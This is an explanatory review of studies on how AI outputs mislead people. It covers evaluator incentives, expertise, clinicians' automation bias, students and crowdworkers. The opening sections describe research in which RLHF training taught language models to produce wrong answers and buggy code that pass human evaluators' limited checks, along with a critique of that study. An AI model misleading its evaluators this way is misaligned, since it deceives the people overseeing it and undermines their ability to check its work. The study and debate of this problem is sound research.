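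The models' accuracy barely improved. Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rates only from problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase did not come from a different mix of questions. After the model's training, evaluators in the first row were wrong more than half the time. The study had no control condition, so it shows how much the training increased false acceptance but does not measure how misleading the outputs were.

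Most evaluators did worse on the trained model's outputs, so the increase did not come from just a few gullible ones. The researchers also checked whether evaluators had tried less hard on those outputs. They tried slightly harder on the trained model's programs, spending 558 seconds compared with 540 on the original model's, and writing slightly more tests. On reading questions, they used the full three minutes for both models. This is weaker evidence of effort than it looks, because people who had given up and people still searching the passage could both have reached the limit.

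The programming result shows how training can exploit limited checking. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated human approval by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, the model's incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. An evaluator with an hour might well have caught it, but the study did not vary the time limit. It also did not vary the evaluators' ability, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

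They had also screened their evaluators. They hired 45 people for the reading task, had each judge ten practice arguments, then dropped ten for low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model said. They began with 20 programmers and kept half, removing those who submitted answers in the style of ChatGPT or wrote careless tests. Without this screening, false acceptance would probably have been higher for both versions of the model.

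### What the critics found

The models had about seven billion parameters and were far weaker than current ones, so the exact rates are a poor guide to present-day chatbots. A more serious objection concerns the training itself. In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that the software had cut the reading passages so short that 86–88% of the training examples lacked the information needed to answer. The program that assigned the rewards did not receive the passage at all, so the model could learn to sound right but had no way to learn to answer correctly.

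The three critics reran the training for one of the two reading set-ups, using a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the earlier pattern of rising rewards with stagnant accuracy disappeared. They did not repeat the human evaluation. The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* that shortening texts is common in training and that they had withheld the passage on purpose, because real people with limited time cannot check long sources either.

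The critics are more convincing about what ordinary training does. A developer who noticed that most examples were unanswerable would fix them, and the paper did not mention the problem. But the critique does not undermine the human results, which are the useful part for understanding how time and pay affect readers. Regardless of how the misleading arguments arose, well-paid and experienced readers with three minutes each accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers that came with them.

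### Why the form of the bonus matters

The programming evaluators also reported their confidence, which affected their bonus. They received $9 for a correct judgement with 100% confidence, $4 for a correct one with 75% confidence, $2 for either "unsure" or an incorrect judgement with 75% confidence, and $1 for an incorrect one with 100% confidence. Wen and colleagues note that this is not a *proper scoring rule*, which would pay people the most, on average, for reporting exactly what they believe.

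To see why, let p be the chance that the evaluator's judgement is right. The expected payments are

- 100% confidence: 9p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 8p
- 75% confidence: 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p
- unsure: 2

Someone with no idea whether the program works (p = 0.5) would earn an average of $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by choosing "unsure". Claiming certainty pays best on average, however confident the person really is. The researchers deliberately discouraged people from choosing "unsure", and they warn against treating the reported confidence as true probabilities.

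A proper alternative would base the payment on the squared error of the reported belief b, for example $9 × (1 − (b − t)²), where t is 1 if the program is correct and 0 if it is not. A person who is 60% sure that the program is correct then expects $6.84 for reporting 60%, $5.40 for reporting 100% and $6.75 for reporting 50%. Reporting the true belief pays the most, but only 9 cents more than reporting 50%, and most people could not work that out. Some economists prefer simple all-or-nothing bonuses for this reason.

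The choice matters a lot when researchers measure belief instead of counting acceptances. Suppose belief in a false claim is 0.40 in the control group and 0.60 in the group that saw the output, which raises the squared error by 0.20. If everyone reports certainty to earn more, the control group reports 0 and the other group reports 1, so measured misleadingness is 1.00 instead of 0.20. If belief instead rises from 0.60 to 0.90, the squared error rises by 0.45, but both groups report 1 and measured misleadingness is 0. The false acceptance rates in the table are less vulnerable to this distortion because they depend only on whether reported confidence in the output exceeded 50%. Still, "unsure" counted as not accepting, so pushing undecided people to pick a side probably raised the rates for both models.

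People did not always give the answers that would have paid them most. When the trained model fooled the programming evaluators, they mostly called the incorrect program correct with 75% confidence, although claiming 100% would have paid more on average. The researchers suggest that the evaluators knew the problems were hard and were reluctant to declare any program free of bugs.

### Experiments that change the reward

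Wen and colleagues paid everyone on the same terms within each task, so their study cannot show what effect the bonus had. Other experiments have varied the reward. In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi reasoning problems that people commonly get wrong. Some students could earn a bonus of about $1.30 for a correct answer and others about $130, which was more than the median student's monthly income.

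The large bonus made students spend 39% longer on each problem, but their answers hardly improved except on the Cognitive Reflection Test, where correct answers rose from 38% to 48%. This test uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. For instance, if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 shillings, not 10. The large bonus made no statistically significant difference on the other five tasks, which included estimating the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram. Researchers the team had asked for predictions expected performance to improve by about 25% on average.

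Enke and colleagues conclude that people who fail the harder problems usually lack the right way of thinking about them, and that more effort does not fix this. The study did not involve AI, but misleading outputs also differ in whether effort helps people catch the error. A receiver who stands to lose a month's income will probably notice that the figures in a chatbot's budget do not add up. The same receiver may study a misused statistic for ten minutes and still believe the conclusion.

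Payments for judging news have had a different effect, mainly making people fairer to their political opponents. In four experiments, researchers showed 3,364 Americans political headlines and offered some of them up to $1 for telling true from false. In the first experiment, the bonus raised the average score from 10.4 to 11.0 out of 16. Almost all of the improvement came from true headlines that favoured the other party, which participants accepted 38% of the time without the bonus and 52% of the time with it. Belief in the false headlines did not fall significantly, and no single false headline became less believable. A researcher who looked only at overall accuracy would wrongly conclude that the payment had helped people resist misinformation.

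Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested the effect of rewards when AI advice is misleading. They asked people about obscure visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and gave some of them access to AI answers that were nearly always wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. Some earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while others' pay did not depend on accuracy.

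In the third study, participants were reminded of the stakes before every question. Access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 11% when accuracy did not affect pay, and from 27% to 16% when it did, so the drop shrank from 17 points to 11. Participants with money at stake asked for the AI's advice less often (4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3) and declined to answer more often (8% of the time instead of 2%). In the second study, participants were told the stakes only once. The drop was 18 points without money at stake and 16 points with it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The comparison suggests that reminding people of a bonus may matter as much as its size, although the two studies also differed in whether participants were asked about their confidence.

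These results don't fit the cost-benefit calculation above, since 10 cents is hardly worth a minute of anyone's time. People seem to treat a small bonus partly as a signal that accuracy matters. But neither the bonus nor the reminders came close to undoing the harm. Marcoccia and colleagues describe a similar result from Shaw and Nave (2026). In those experiments, a faulty AI made people less accurate and more confident, and neither incentives nor time pressure eliminated the effect.

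Bonuses may also encourage people to break the rules. Biswas and colleagues removed 35 of their 293 submissions for rule-breaking, such as trying to get at the solutions stored behind the website. They had no group without a bonus, so it is unclear how much of the rule-breaking the bonuses caused. Higher pay may also change who signs up, attracting both conscientious people and people who are good at gaming studies. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) is a registered trial that should help to separate these effects. The researchers plan to recruit about 3,000 Americans from Prolific, varying base pay between study listings and bonuses between individuals. The trial is due to run until the end of December 2026.

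### People with something to lose

Higher pay can make crowdworkers spend more time on an output, as people with a lot at stake do, but it does not remove the other differences between the two groups.

Consider a professional who is liable for errors. The reading bonus in the experiment by Wen and colleagues was symmetrical, because accepting a wrong answer cost the evaluator $1.50 and so did rejecting a right one. Under such a scheme it makes sense to accept any answer that seems more than 50% likely to be correct. For a lawyer, accepting an invented court case may cost far more than wasting time on a genuine one. If L is the cost of accepting a wrong answer and G the cost of rejecting a right one, the lawyer should accept only when

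probability that the answer is correct > L / (L + G)

If L is 19 times G, the threshold for accepting an answer is 95%. Suppose an output makes a wrong answer seem 80% likely to be correct. The panel accepts it and the lawyer does not, though both hold the same mistaken belief. The panel's false acceptance rate would overstate how often lawyers act on bad answers, but measured misleadingness would be the same for both because it uses the belief. This is a good reason to ask panels for probabilities as well as verdicts. Researchers can also set a bonus that penalises one kind of error more than the other. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) moved some way towards this. It told participants who judged AI-assisted diagnoses that they would earn £4.50 but could lose it if their accuracy fell below 90%, though this rule still treated both kinds of error alike.

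Professionals who are liable for their mistakes may still not check carefully. Like a crowdworker, a professional with forty cases to clear in a day has a time limit, and may be paid for each case completed.

Patients have more at stake than any payment could give a panel. They also usually have no three-minute limit, so they can reread the answer, sleep on it or ask a pharmacist. But a person who has found a lump may badly want to hear that it is harmless, and so may be more easily misled into believing it is. Paying panel members doesn't create that hope or the fear behind it, whether they get a bonus or the kind of flat fee that an Oxford study of medical chatbots paid its participants.

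Students' incentives differ between homework and exams. A student rushing to finish homework gains by handing in something plausible quickly, much like a crowdworker on a flat fee. When revising for an exam, a student can lose marks for false beliefs picked up from a chatbot, but finds this out only weeks later. A bonus paid at the end of a 15-minute study also rewards accuracy, as an exam does, but the reward is immediate, and participants have no time to forget the AI's explanation or find a better one in a textbook.

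Researchers can test how much effort matters by randomly assigning several bonus levels within the same panel. If a tenfold larger bonus makes people spend longer on the output but doesn't change its effect on their beliefs, lack of effort probably doesn't explain why the output misleads them, and high stakes alone are unlikely to protect the target users. If the effect shrinks, studies at the usual rate of pay overstate the danger to people who take more care. Estimating the effect on someone whose health or career is at stake would still mean extrapolating well beyond the bonuses tested.

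### The question itself makes people suspicious

Workers with experience of deception studies may arrive suspicious, but the question "Is this answer correct?" can make any evaluator suspicious, because it implies that the answer might be wrong. Evaluators also soon learn that mistakes are common. In the study by Wen and colleagues, about half the outputs were wrong by design. By contrast, someone whose chatbot has been right twenty times in a row has good reason to stop checking.

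The reading evaluators had three minutes to catch the trained model's wrong answers, and they accepted most of them. Ordinary readers, who aren't assigned to look for errors, would probably accept more in the same time, but they might accept fewer if they had several hours and a real interest in the passage.

The wording of a task can influence answers nearly as much as money. In the last of the news experiments, some participants got no bonus but read a short text saying that most people value accuracy, and were told they would get feedback on their answers. They accepted 44% of the true headlines that favoured the other party, compared with 35% in the control group and 49% among those paid for accuracy. But everyone in that experiment had to judge headlines, so it does not show how people read when they are not asked to judge.

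To measure how much being asked to judge an output keeps people from being misled by it, researchers can randomly split a panel in half and give both halves the same output. One half judges whether the output is correct, then answers a question about its subject. The other half receives the output as help with another task, such as planning a meal for a guest with an allergy, and answers only the question. If the second half ends up with more false beliefs, the first half was misled less because it was asked to judge the output.

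## Students, lay readers and domain experts

A bonus may persuade crowdworkers to look for errors, but they still have to know enough to find them. They usually know less about a technical subject than the professionals who will use an AI system for it. But knowledge also gives people more ways to be misled, so a panel does not necessarily exaggerate the danger to experts or measure it accurately for everyone else.

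### What a receiver needs to know

St John's wort, a herbal remedy for low mood, speeds up the breakdown of many drugs and can make the contraceptive pill fail. A chatbot might wrongly tell a woman on the pill that the herb does not affect other medicines. She will notice that something is wrong if she remembers a warning from the packet. But if she has never heard that herbs can interfere with drugs, even careful reading won't help her, because the claim conflicts with nothing she knows.

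Noticing the conflict is not enough, because the packet could be out of date. She also has to know how to check, perhaps by looking up the herb in a list of drug interactions. Some checks take only arithmetic and a couple of facts. One question in the experiments by Jones and colleagues was whether a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. The chatbot repeatedly said that Mount Everest would stand about 0.15 mm high on a 57 mm ball. Anyone who knows that Everest is about 8.8 km high and the Earth about 12,700 km across can work out that the true figure is 57 × 8.8 / 12,700, or about 0.04 mm. In these conversations the chatbot was arguing for the right answer, so people who accepted the wrong figure could still end up with a true belief about which was smoother.

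Omissions are harder to spot. The chatbot might describe the herb's benefits and common side effects accurately but never mention the pill. A pharmacist would expect a warning and notice that it was missing, but a lay reader would not know to expect one and would see no false statement to question. Even researchers find this kind of error hard to identify. Two members of Jones and colleagues' team labelled the chatbot's tactics using questions the team had written. They agreed least about which statements were misleading without being false, scoring 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their scores for everything else ranged from 0.48 to 0.86.

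All this assumes that the receiver's beliefs are true. Jones and colleagues pooled their four experiments and found that confidence protected right answers much better than wrong ones. Among people who started with the right answer, the chatbot's estimated chance of talking them out of it fell from 82% for those 50% confident to 60% for those 90% confident. Among people who started with the wrong answer, it fell only from 83% to 77%. That is encouraging, but 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The advantage for true beliefs also disappeared when people saw a bare hint instead of having a conversation, perhaps because a hint contains no argument to find a flaw in.

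Experts also have mistaken beliefs, and an AI output can entrench them. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of voice assistants for self-diagnosis, describes an experiment in which the AI's advice matched a pathologist's flawed estimate of how much of a tissue sample was tumour. The advice reinforced the estimate, and no disagreement alerted the pathologist to the error. The squared-error measure counts this as harm even though the pathologist made the mistake before seeing the advice.

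### Why beginners may not be the most misled

Suppose a chatbot says that St John's wort has no effect on CYP3A4, a liver enzyme. A pharmacist knows this is false, and a lay reader probably draws no conclusion from it. But a pharmacy student may have learned that CYP3A4 breaks down contraceptive hormones and not yet that the herb increases the enzyme's activity. The student can then reason correctly from the false statement to the false conclusion that the herb is safe to take with the pill.

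A simple model shows what this does to a comparison between groups. Let u be the chance that a receiver understands what the false statement implies, n the chance of noticing that it conflicts with something they know, and k the chance that someone who notices can establish the truth. Then

chance of being misled = u × (1 − n × k)

The results below are based on invented but plausible numbers. The last column applies when the chatbot states the conclusion in plain words ("it is safe with the pill"), so everyone understands it and u is 1.

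| Receiver | u | n | k | Misled by the technical statement | Misled by the plain one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay reader | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 27% | 90% |
| Pharmacy student | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 64% | 80% |
| Pharmacist | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 28% | 28% |

The technical statement affected the lay panel and pharmacists almost equally, but it affected students more than twice as much. A researcher who tested it only on the panel and pharmacists could wrongly conclude that knowledge doesn't matter here and that the panel can stand in for students as well. With the plain wording, the panel would slightly overstate the danger to students and overstate the danger to pharmacists by a factor of three. Whether a lay panel overstates or understates the danger can therefore depend on how technical the output is.

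Some evidence suggests that beginners learn little from elaborate explanations. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) tested several forms of AI tutoring on learners with little prior knowledge and found no evidence that adding a personalised explanation to a generic one improved learning. It suggests that such explanations may help advanced learners, while novices are not equipped to understand them. If detailed explanations that are meant to be correct have little effect on beginners, the same may be true of detailed wrong ones, though beginners can still copy the wrong answer.

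Experts may also be more easily persuaded by evidence that looks good. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) describes an earlier study by Morrison and colleagues, in which people with different levels of expertise identified birds with an AI's help. The AI sometimes named the wrong species and supported its answer with photographs that correctly showed the species it had named. Experts were more likely than others to be misled by this. One possible reason is that experts notice similarities between species that beginners miss.

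### Professionals given wrong advice

Most of the measurements on professionals come from medicine. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 hospital clinicians written cases of patients who were struggling to breathe. The clinicians decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive lung disease or any combination of the three. They did three cases alone and then six with an AI that scored the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100. The software hid the scores that were likely to be wrong from about half of the clinicians and showed every score to the other 125.

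On the conditions that the AI mostly got wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time alone and 50% of the time when they saw its scores. Random guessing between treating and not treating would also have been right 50% of the time. The AI was right on only about 10% of these predictions, so clinicians who always copied it would have scored about 10%. The drop from 62% to 50% is what would happen if they had copied the AI in only 23% of decisions, since (62 − 50) / (62 − 10) = 0.23, and ignored it in the rest.

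Wrong scores had a larger effect on people with less training. Physicians' accuracy fell by 10 points, while that of physician assistants and nurse practitioners fell by 18. The assistants and nurse practitioners had been slightly more accurate than physicians when working alone (66% against 62%), so weaker skill at the task does not explain their larger drop. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that people who normally work under a physician's supervision may have less confidence in their own judgement or be readier to agree with an outside opinion. If so, the difference is partly due to status. The comparison was exploratory and included too few people for a significance test.

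*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that they believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

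| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made hardly any difference when the suggestion was right, but a difference of about 26 points when it was wrong. A trial of the same system with only correct suggestions would have found almost no difference between novices and veterans. The radiologists always saw a suggestion, so the table has no results for unaided reading. The falls of 37 to 60 points therefore combine the harm of a wrong suggestion with the loss of a right one, and cannot be compared with the 12 points that Jabbour and colleagues measured against unaided decisions.

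Other studies also find that professionals are vulnerable, especially inexperienced ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without it. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often. The source of the advice may matter less than its content. Gaube and colleagues ran an experiment in which people wrote all the advice but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inaccurate advice reduced clinicians' accuracy regardless of its label.

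The people who benefit most from good advice are often also the most harmed by wrong advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a chatbot's list of possible diagnoses improved the performance of less-experienced physicians but not that of specialists in blood disorders. Biased output sharply reduced this improvement. These results are consistent with less-experienced physicians giving the chatbot's opinion more weight, whether it is right or wrong.

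### When experts read the evidence

*AI Consilium* (2026), which proposes a test of AI second opinions, summarises results that cast doubt on developers' frequent hope that explanations and citations will let experts catch an AI's mistakes. A systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove this harm. Written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

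Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, looked more closely at what happens when physicians examine an AI system's sources. They built a system that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, nearly half of them with at least ten years' experience after residency, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw the system's answer and citations, judged whether each citation supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

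The system was useful overall. Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But in 48 decisions the physician had been right and the system was wrong, and physicians kept their correct answer in only 31 of these (65%). They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the citations supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

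It takes medical training to judge whether a guideline passage supports a diagnosis. That training let the physicians reject about half of the wrong answers almost every time, but it also led them to accept most of the others, because the cited source seemed to fit. A lay panel would probably have treated the two sets of citations much more alike. Still, Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who already found the answer persuasive may have read the source more generously, despite being reminded above each rating to judge the two separately. The gap between 35% and 92% may therefore overstate the effect of the citations themselves.

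These percentages exclude cases in which the physician was wrong to begin with, so they measure how easily people give up a right answer, not how misleading the system was on average. Comparing them across tasks is also risky. On the same kind of measure, crowdworkers and students with no expected expertise in Casolin and colleagues' own bird experiment kept their right answers 73% to 89% of the time, depending on the type of explanation. The dermatologists kept theirs less often, probably because they faced an answer with a medical source attached, while the amateurs had reference pictures to compare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise notes that over-reliance on automated advice seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

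### Physicians and lay raters on the same answers

A direct test would ask experts and lay people the same question about the same wrong outputs. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, did half of this. They collected answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to 30 questions posted on a medical forum. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers on five-point scales without knowing which model had written them.

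However, the two groups answered different questions. Physicians rated medical accuracy, completeness, logic, urgency and potential harm, while lay people rated whether the advice was trustworthy, easy to understand and clear about what to do next.

| Average rating | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy (physicians) | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness (physicians) | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
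| Trustworthiness (lay) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Ease of understanding (lay) | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Clear steps to take (lay) | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that physicians told the models apart while lay people rated them all about equally well. This holds for trust, where the models differ by 0.15 points, compared with 0.54 for medical accuracy. But lay ratings of how clearly an answer set out the next steps differ by 0.71 points and rank the models in the same order as the physicians did. Lay people could evidently see differences between the answers, but those differences had little influence on their trust.

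A better test is whether lay people trusted the more accurate answers from the same model. The correlation between lay trust and physician-rated accuracy was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.12 for Claude and 0.03 for ChatGPT. Noise in the ratings limits how high these figures could go. The reliability of the averaged ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.49 for the physicians and 0.50 for the lay group, and a standard formula from test theory gives

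observed correlation = true correlation × √(0.49 × 0.50) ≈ 0.5 × true correlation

So even if trust had followed accuracy perfectly, the study would probably have shown a correlation of only about 0.5. Gemini's correlation is close to that limit. The other models' correlations are well below it, but each is based on only 30 questions. With five physicians and ten lay people, the study provides little evidence about why the models differ.

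The study also does not show that anyone was misled. Participants did not report what they believed about the medical question before or after reading, and there was no control condition. The lay group averaged about 25 years old, and half were studying for a bachelor's degree, so they are a poor guide to older patients.

### Students and a chatbot that is always wrong

Much of the writing about students infers the likely effects of a chatbot's errors from the errors themselves. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on statistics exams and separated errors that students would easily notice from convincing but wrong explanations of a concept. In one easily noticed error, the feedback on a question about dog and cat ownership mentioned birds and fish. Students may even learn from catching such an error, but they could absorb a convincing wrong explanation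 without noticing. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) similarly argues that errors in computer science courses are hardest to detect for learners who are already confused. Both arguments are plausible, but neither study measured what students came to believe.

*Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students* (2026) tested students and found that chatbot output could help or hinder them depending on the task. It calls for a larger study to establish how reliable the effect is. Wen and colleagues paid computer science and engineering students to judge programs, and the students accepted nearly half of the trained model's incorrect programs, so some training in a subject doesn't guarantee that people will catch errors in it.

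Jones and colleagues ran the most informative experiments on students, using psychology undergraduates in their first three. Each student answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. The student then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the chatbot built up a record of being always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it argued against the student's answer to a question the student was very unsure about. Average confidence in that answer was 21% in the first experiment and 23% in the second.

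Students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after every conversation, but those in the second did not. The table shows how many students adopted the chatbot's answer to the fifth question.

| Chatbot's record | Students told the correct answers | Students not told |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Students who didn't have the correct answers followed a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row as readily as one that had been right four times. Some of this is guessing, since people who are that unsure often change their answer anyway. Jones and colleagues put the rate of switching by chance at 40% in the first experiment. The students knew very little about these questions, and they were no harder to persuade of a false answer than of a true one.

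The third experiment made persuasion harder by ending with the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The researchers randomly assigned students to learn the correct answers or not. Among students who learned them, 67% gave up their right answer to a chatbot that had always been right before, and 21% to one that had always been wrong. Among those who did not, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Confident knowledge of the answer thus cut the chatbot's success roughly in half, but although students resisted some of its false claims along the way, they were no warier of it afterwards.

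Participants also rated their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. Those who claimed more expertise were slightly more accurate and more confident before the conversations, but were no better at resisting the chatbot. Participants who enjoyed hard thinking did resist it better. The first three experiments measured this trait with a questionnaire, and the chatbot's success rate fell by about 4 points for each standard deviation increase in score.

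Jones and colleagues infer that expertise may protect people less than a willingness to think carefully, but their design makes that hard to tell. They chose each person's questions by confidence and correctness, so a keen physicist and someone who had never studied physics both discussed questions about which they were equally sure or equally unsure. Half of the chosen answers were wrong for both of them. In ordinary use, the physicist would have more right answers to defend, but the selection removed most of that advantage before the conversations began. Also, only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the result concerns people who know a little more than others, not experts.

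### Comparing students with crowdworkers

The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues used Prolific workers because some participants had to play the adviser, and Prolific made it easier to get many people online at once. A good deal else changed too, so the experiment doesn't cleanly compare students with a panel.

| | First experiment | Fourth experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 123 psychology undergraduates | 386 American adults on Prolific |
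| Average age | 21.6 | 36.8 |
| Reward | Course credit | $11 for about 40 minutes |
| Chatbot | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 |
| Questions | 30 | 24 of the same 30 |
| Confidence before the last conversation | 21% | 90% |
| Adopted the answer of a chatbot that had always been right | 95% | 90% |
| Adopted the answer of one that had been right half the time | 80% | 55% |

Differences in confidence alone could explain the 25-point gap in the last row, so it may not mean that crowdworkers are more sceptical than students. More confident people were harder to persuade in every experiment, and the Prolific workers felt nearly certain about the questions they discussed. The six questions that the researchers dropped were also the ones on which the chatbot had most often conceded.

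The third experiment is a fairer comparison because its students were also confident. When they were told the correct answers along the way, 67% abandoned a right answer in favor of one from a chatbot with a perfect record. On Prolific, the chatbot persuaded people of a false answer in 63% of attempts, averaged over a perfect record and a mixed one. The similar rates are mildly reassuring about using one group in place of the other for questions like these. They don't show whether the groups are similar when people never learn the correct answers, because everyone in the fourth experiment was told them. The finding that people go on trusting a consistently wrong chatbot therefore comes only from undergraduates.

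Casolin and colleagues were in a better position to compare populations, since they gave the same task to 95 MTurk workers, 46 people they approached at a university and 133 psychology undergraduates. Participants tried to identify the birds in 12 photographs, saw an AI's suggestion for each and could then change their answer. The AI was right on seven. MTurk workers earned $1.20 plus five cents for each correct final answer, while the others got a coffee voucher or course credit. The paper combines all three groups and splits participants by how many birds they identified correctly before seeing the AI's suggestions, so readers can't tell whether students and crowdworkers responded differently.

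Dividing people by ability can be a misleading way to study the effect of knowledge. People who began below the AI's 58% accuracy improved with its help, and most of the more accurate people hardly changed. But the weaker group could have improved without being able to tell good suggestions from bad ones, since anyone who starts at 40% and copies every suggestion ends at 58%. Copying every suggestion would lower the score of someone who starts at 80% by 22 points.

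A more telling result is that explanations with example photographs made people less likely to keep their right answers than highlighting on the original picture did, but only in the better group. The statistical evidence for this is weak, though the effect is in the same direction as Morrison and colleagues' result with experts. A low score before the AI's suggestion may mean that a person could not tell two sparrows apart or did not bother to look. The split therefore mixes knowledge with effort, and the three groups had different reasons to make an effort.

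Comparisons within a profession come closer to isolating the effect of knowledge, because radiologists with two years' experience and with twenty do the same job and can receive the same pay for a study. They still differ in age and seniority, and perhaps in how willing they are to contradict a machine. Only random assignment removes such differences. Before showing a panel the output, researchers could teach a random half the relevant fact, for example that St John's wort speeds up the breakdown of contraceptive hormones, and give the other half an equally long lesson on something else. Any difference in false beliefs afterwards would be due to that knowledge. A third group, taught only what CYP3A4 does, would show whether a little knowledge can increase false beliefs. Casolin and colleagues could have run a version of this experiment by withholding their reference pictures from a random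 half of the participants.

A short lesson cannot reproduce ten years of practice. To study the effect of that experience, researchers can show the same professionals wrong outputs in their own field and in a neighbouring one, for example by comparing a cardiologist's answers about the heart with the same cardiologist's answers about the skin. This keeps age, pay and temperament constant.

### Claimed expertise

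Researchers who want experts from an online panel usually have to take people's word for it. There is no reliable figure for how often they verify crowdworkers' claims, and few report trying. Jabbour and colleagues do report it, though their study did not use a crowdsourcing platform. Physicians at each hospital emailed the invitation to their colleagues, who only had to confirm their role to take part and receive a $50 gift card. The researchers asked 13 people who had finished unusually quickly at an odd hour to verify their medical training. None replied, and the researchers excluded them all. An open panel has no hospital mailing list to limit who is invited, and people on such panels have claimed degrees and illnesses that they probably don't have.

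False claims of expertise can make a measured effect too large or too small. Suppose a wrong output raises false belief by 10 points among nurses and 25 points among lay people, and 30% of a panel's "nurses" are lay people. The measured effect would be 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 25 = 14.5 points, 45% above the true effect for nurses. If the output were so technical that lay people drew nothing from it, the measured effect would be 7 points. Reweighting the panel by expertise would not help, because the weights would be based on the same false claims.

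Testing people's knowledge is more reliable than asking them about it. Wen and colleagues tested it with their practice tasks. A short quiz on the subject can serve the same purpose if it comes well before the output and covers what a practitioner would know from daily work. It should not mention the fact that the output gets wrong, because that would warn people about the error. A quiz also measures differences among lay people, so researchers can see whether the effect rises or falls with knowledge within the panel. However, participants at home can put the questions to a chatbot.

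## Panel members' own use of AI

An *AI-assisted answer* is a study response that a human participant gave with material help from a chatbot, such as by putting a quiz question to it and submitting the reply. An *AI agent respondent* is software that completes a study with no human answering. A participant who got help with one question may still have read and believed the output under test, but if an agent completed the study, no person has read it.

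AI can also affect a panel when nobody uses it during the study. People who talk to chatbots every day may read an AI's output more warily or more trustingly than other people do. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, call such carry-over effects "spillover". They cite research in which brief use of a chatbot made people's later, unaided ideas less varied. Banning AI during a study can't remove these effects, because they come from earlier use.

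### How often workers get help

Sehgal and colleagues measured AI assistance by examining what workers typed into ChatGPT while taking studies, whereas most estimates rely on workers' own reports or on software that estimates whether a chatbot wrote a text. They recontacted 767 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chat histories to an earlier project. Of these, 425 also shared their Prolific records, and 408 had usable ones. The researchers matched timestamps to find the messages workers had sent during a study. They then used an AI model to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied or materially contributed to an answer. The model's classifications matched a human annotator's on 88 of 100 submissions.

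The records covered 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026. Workers messaged ChatGPT during 1.76% of these submissions and used it to help with an answer in 1.00% of all submissions. The rate did not rise detectably over this period.

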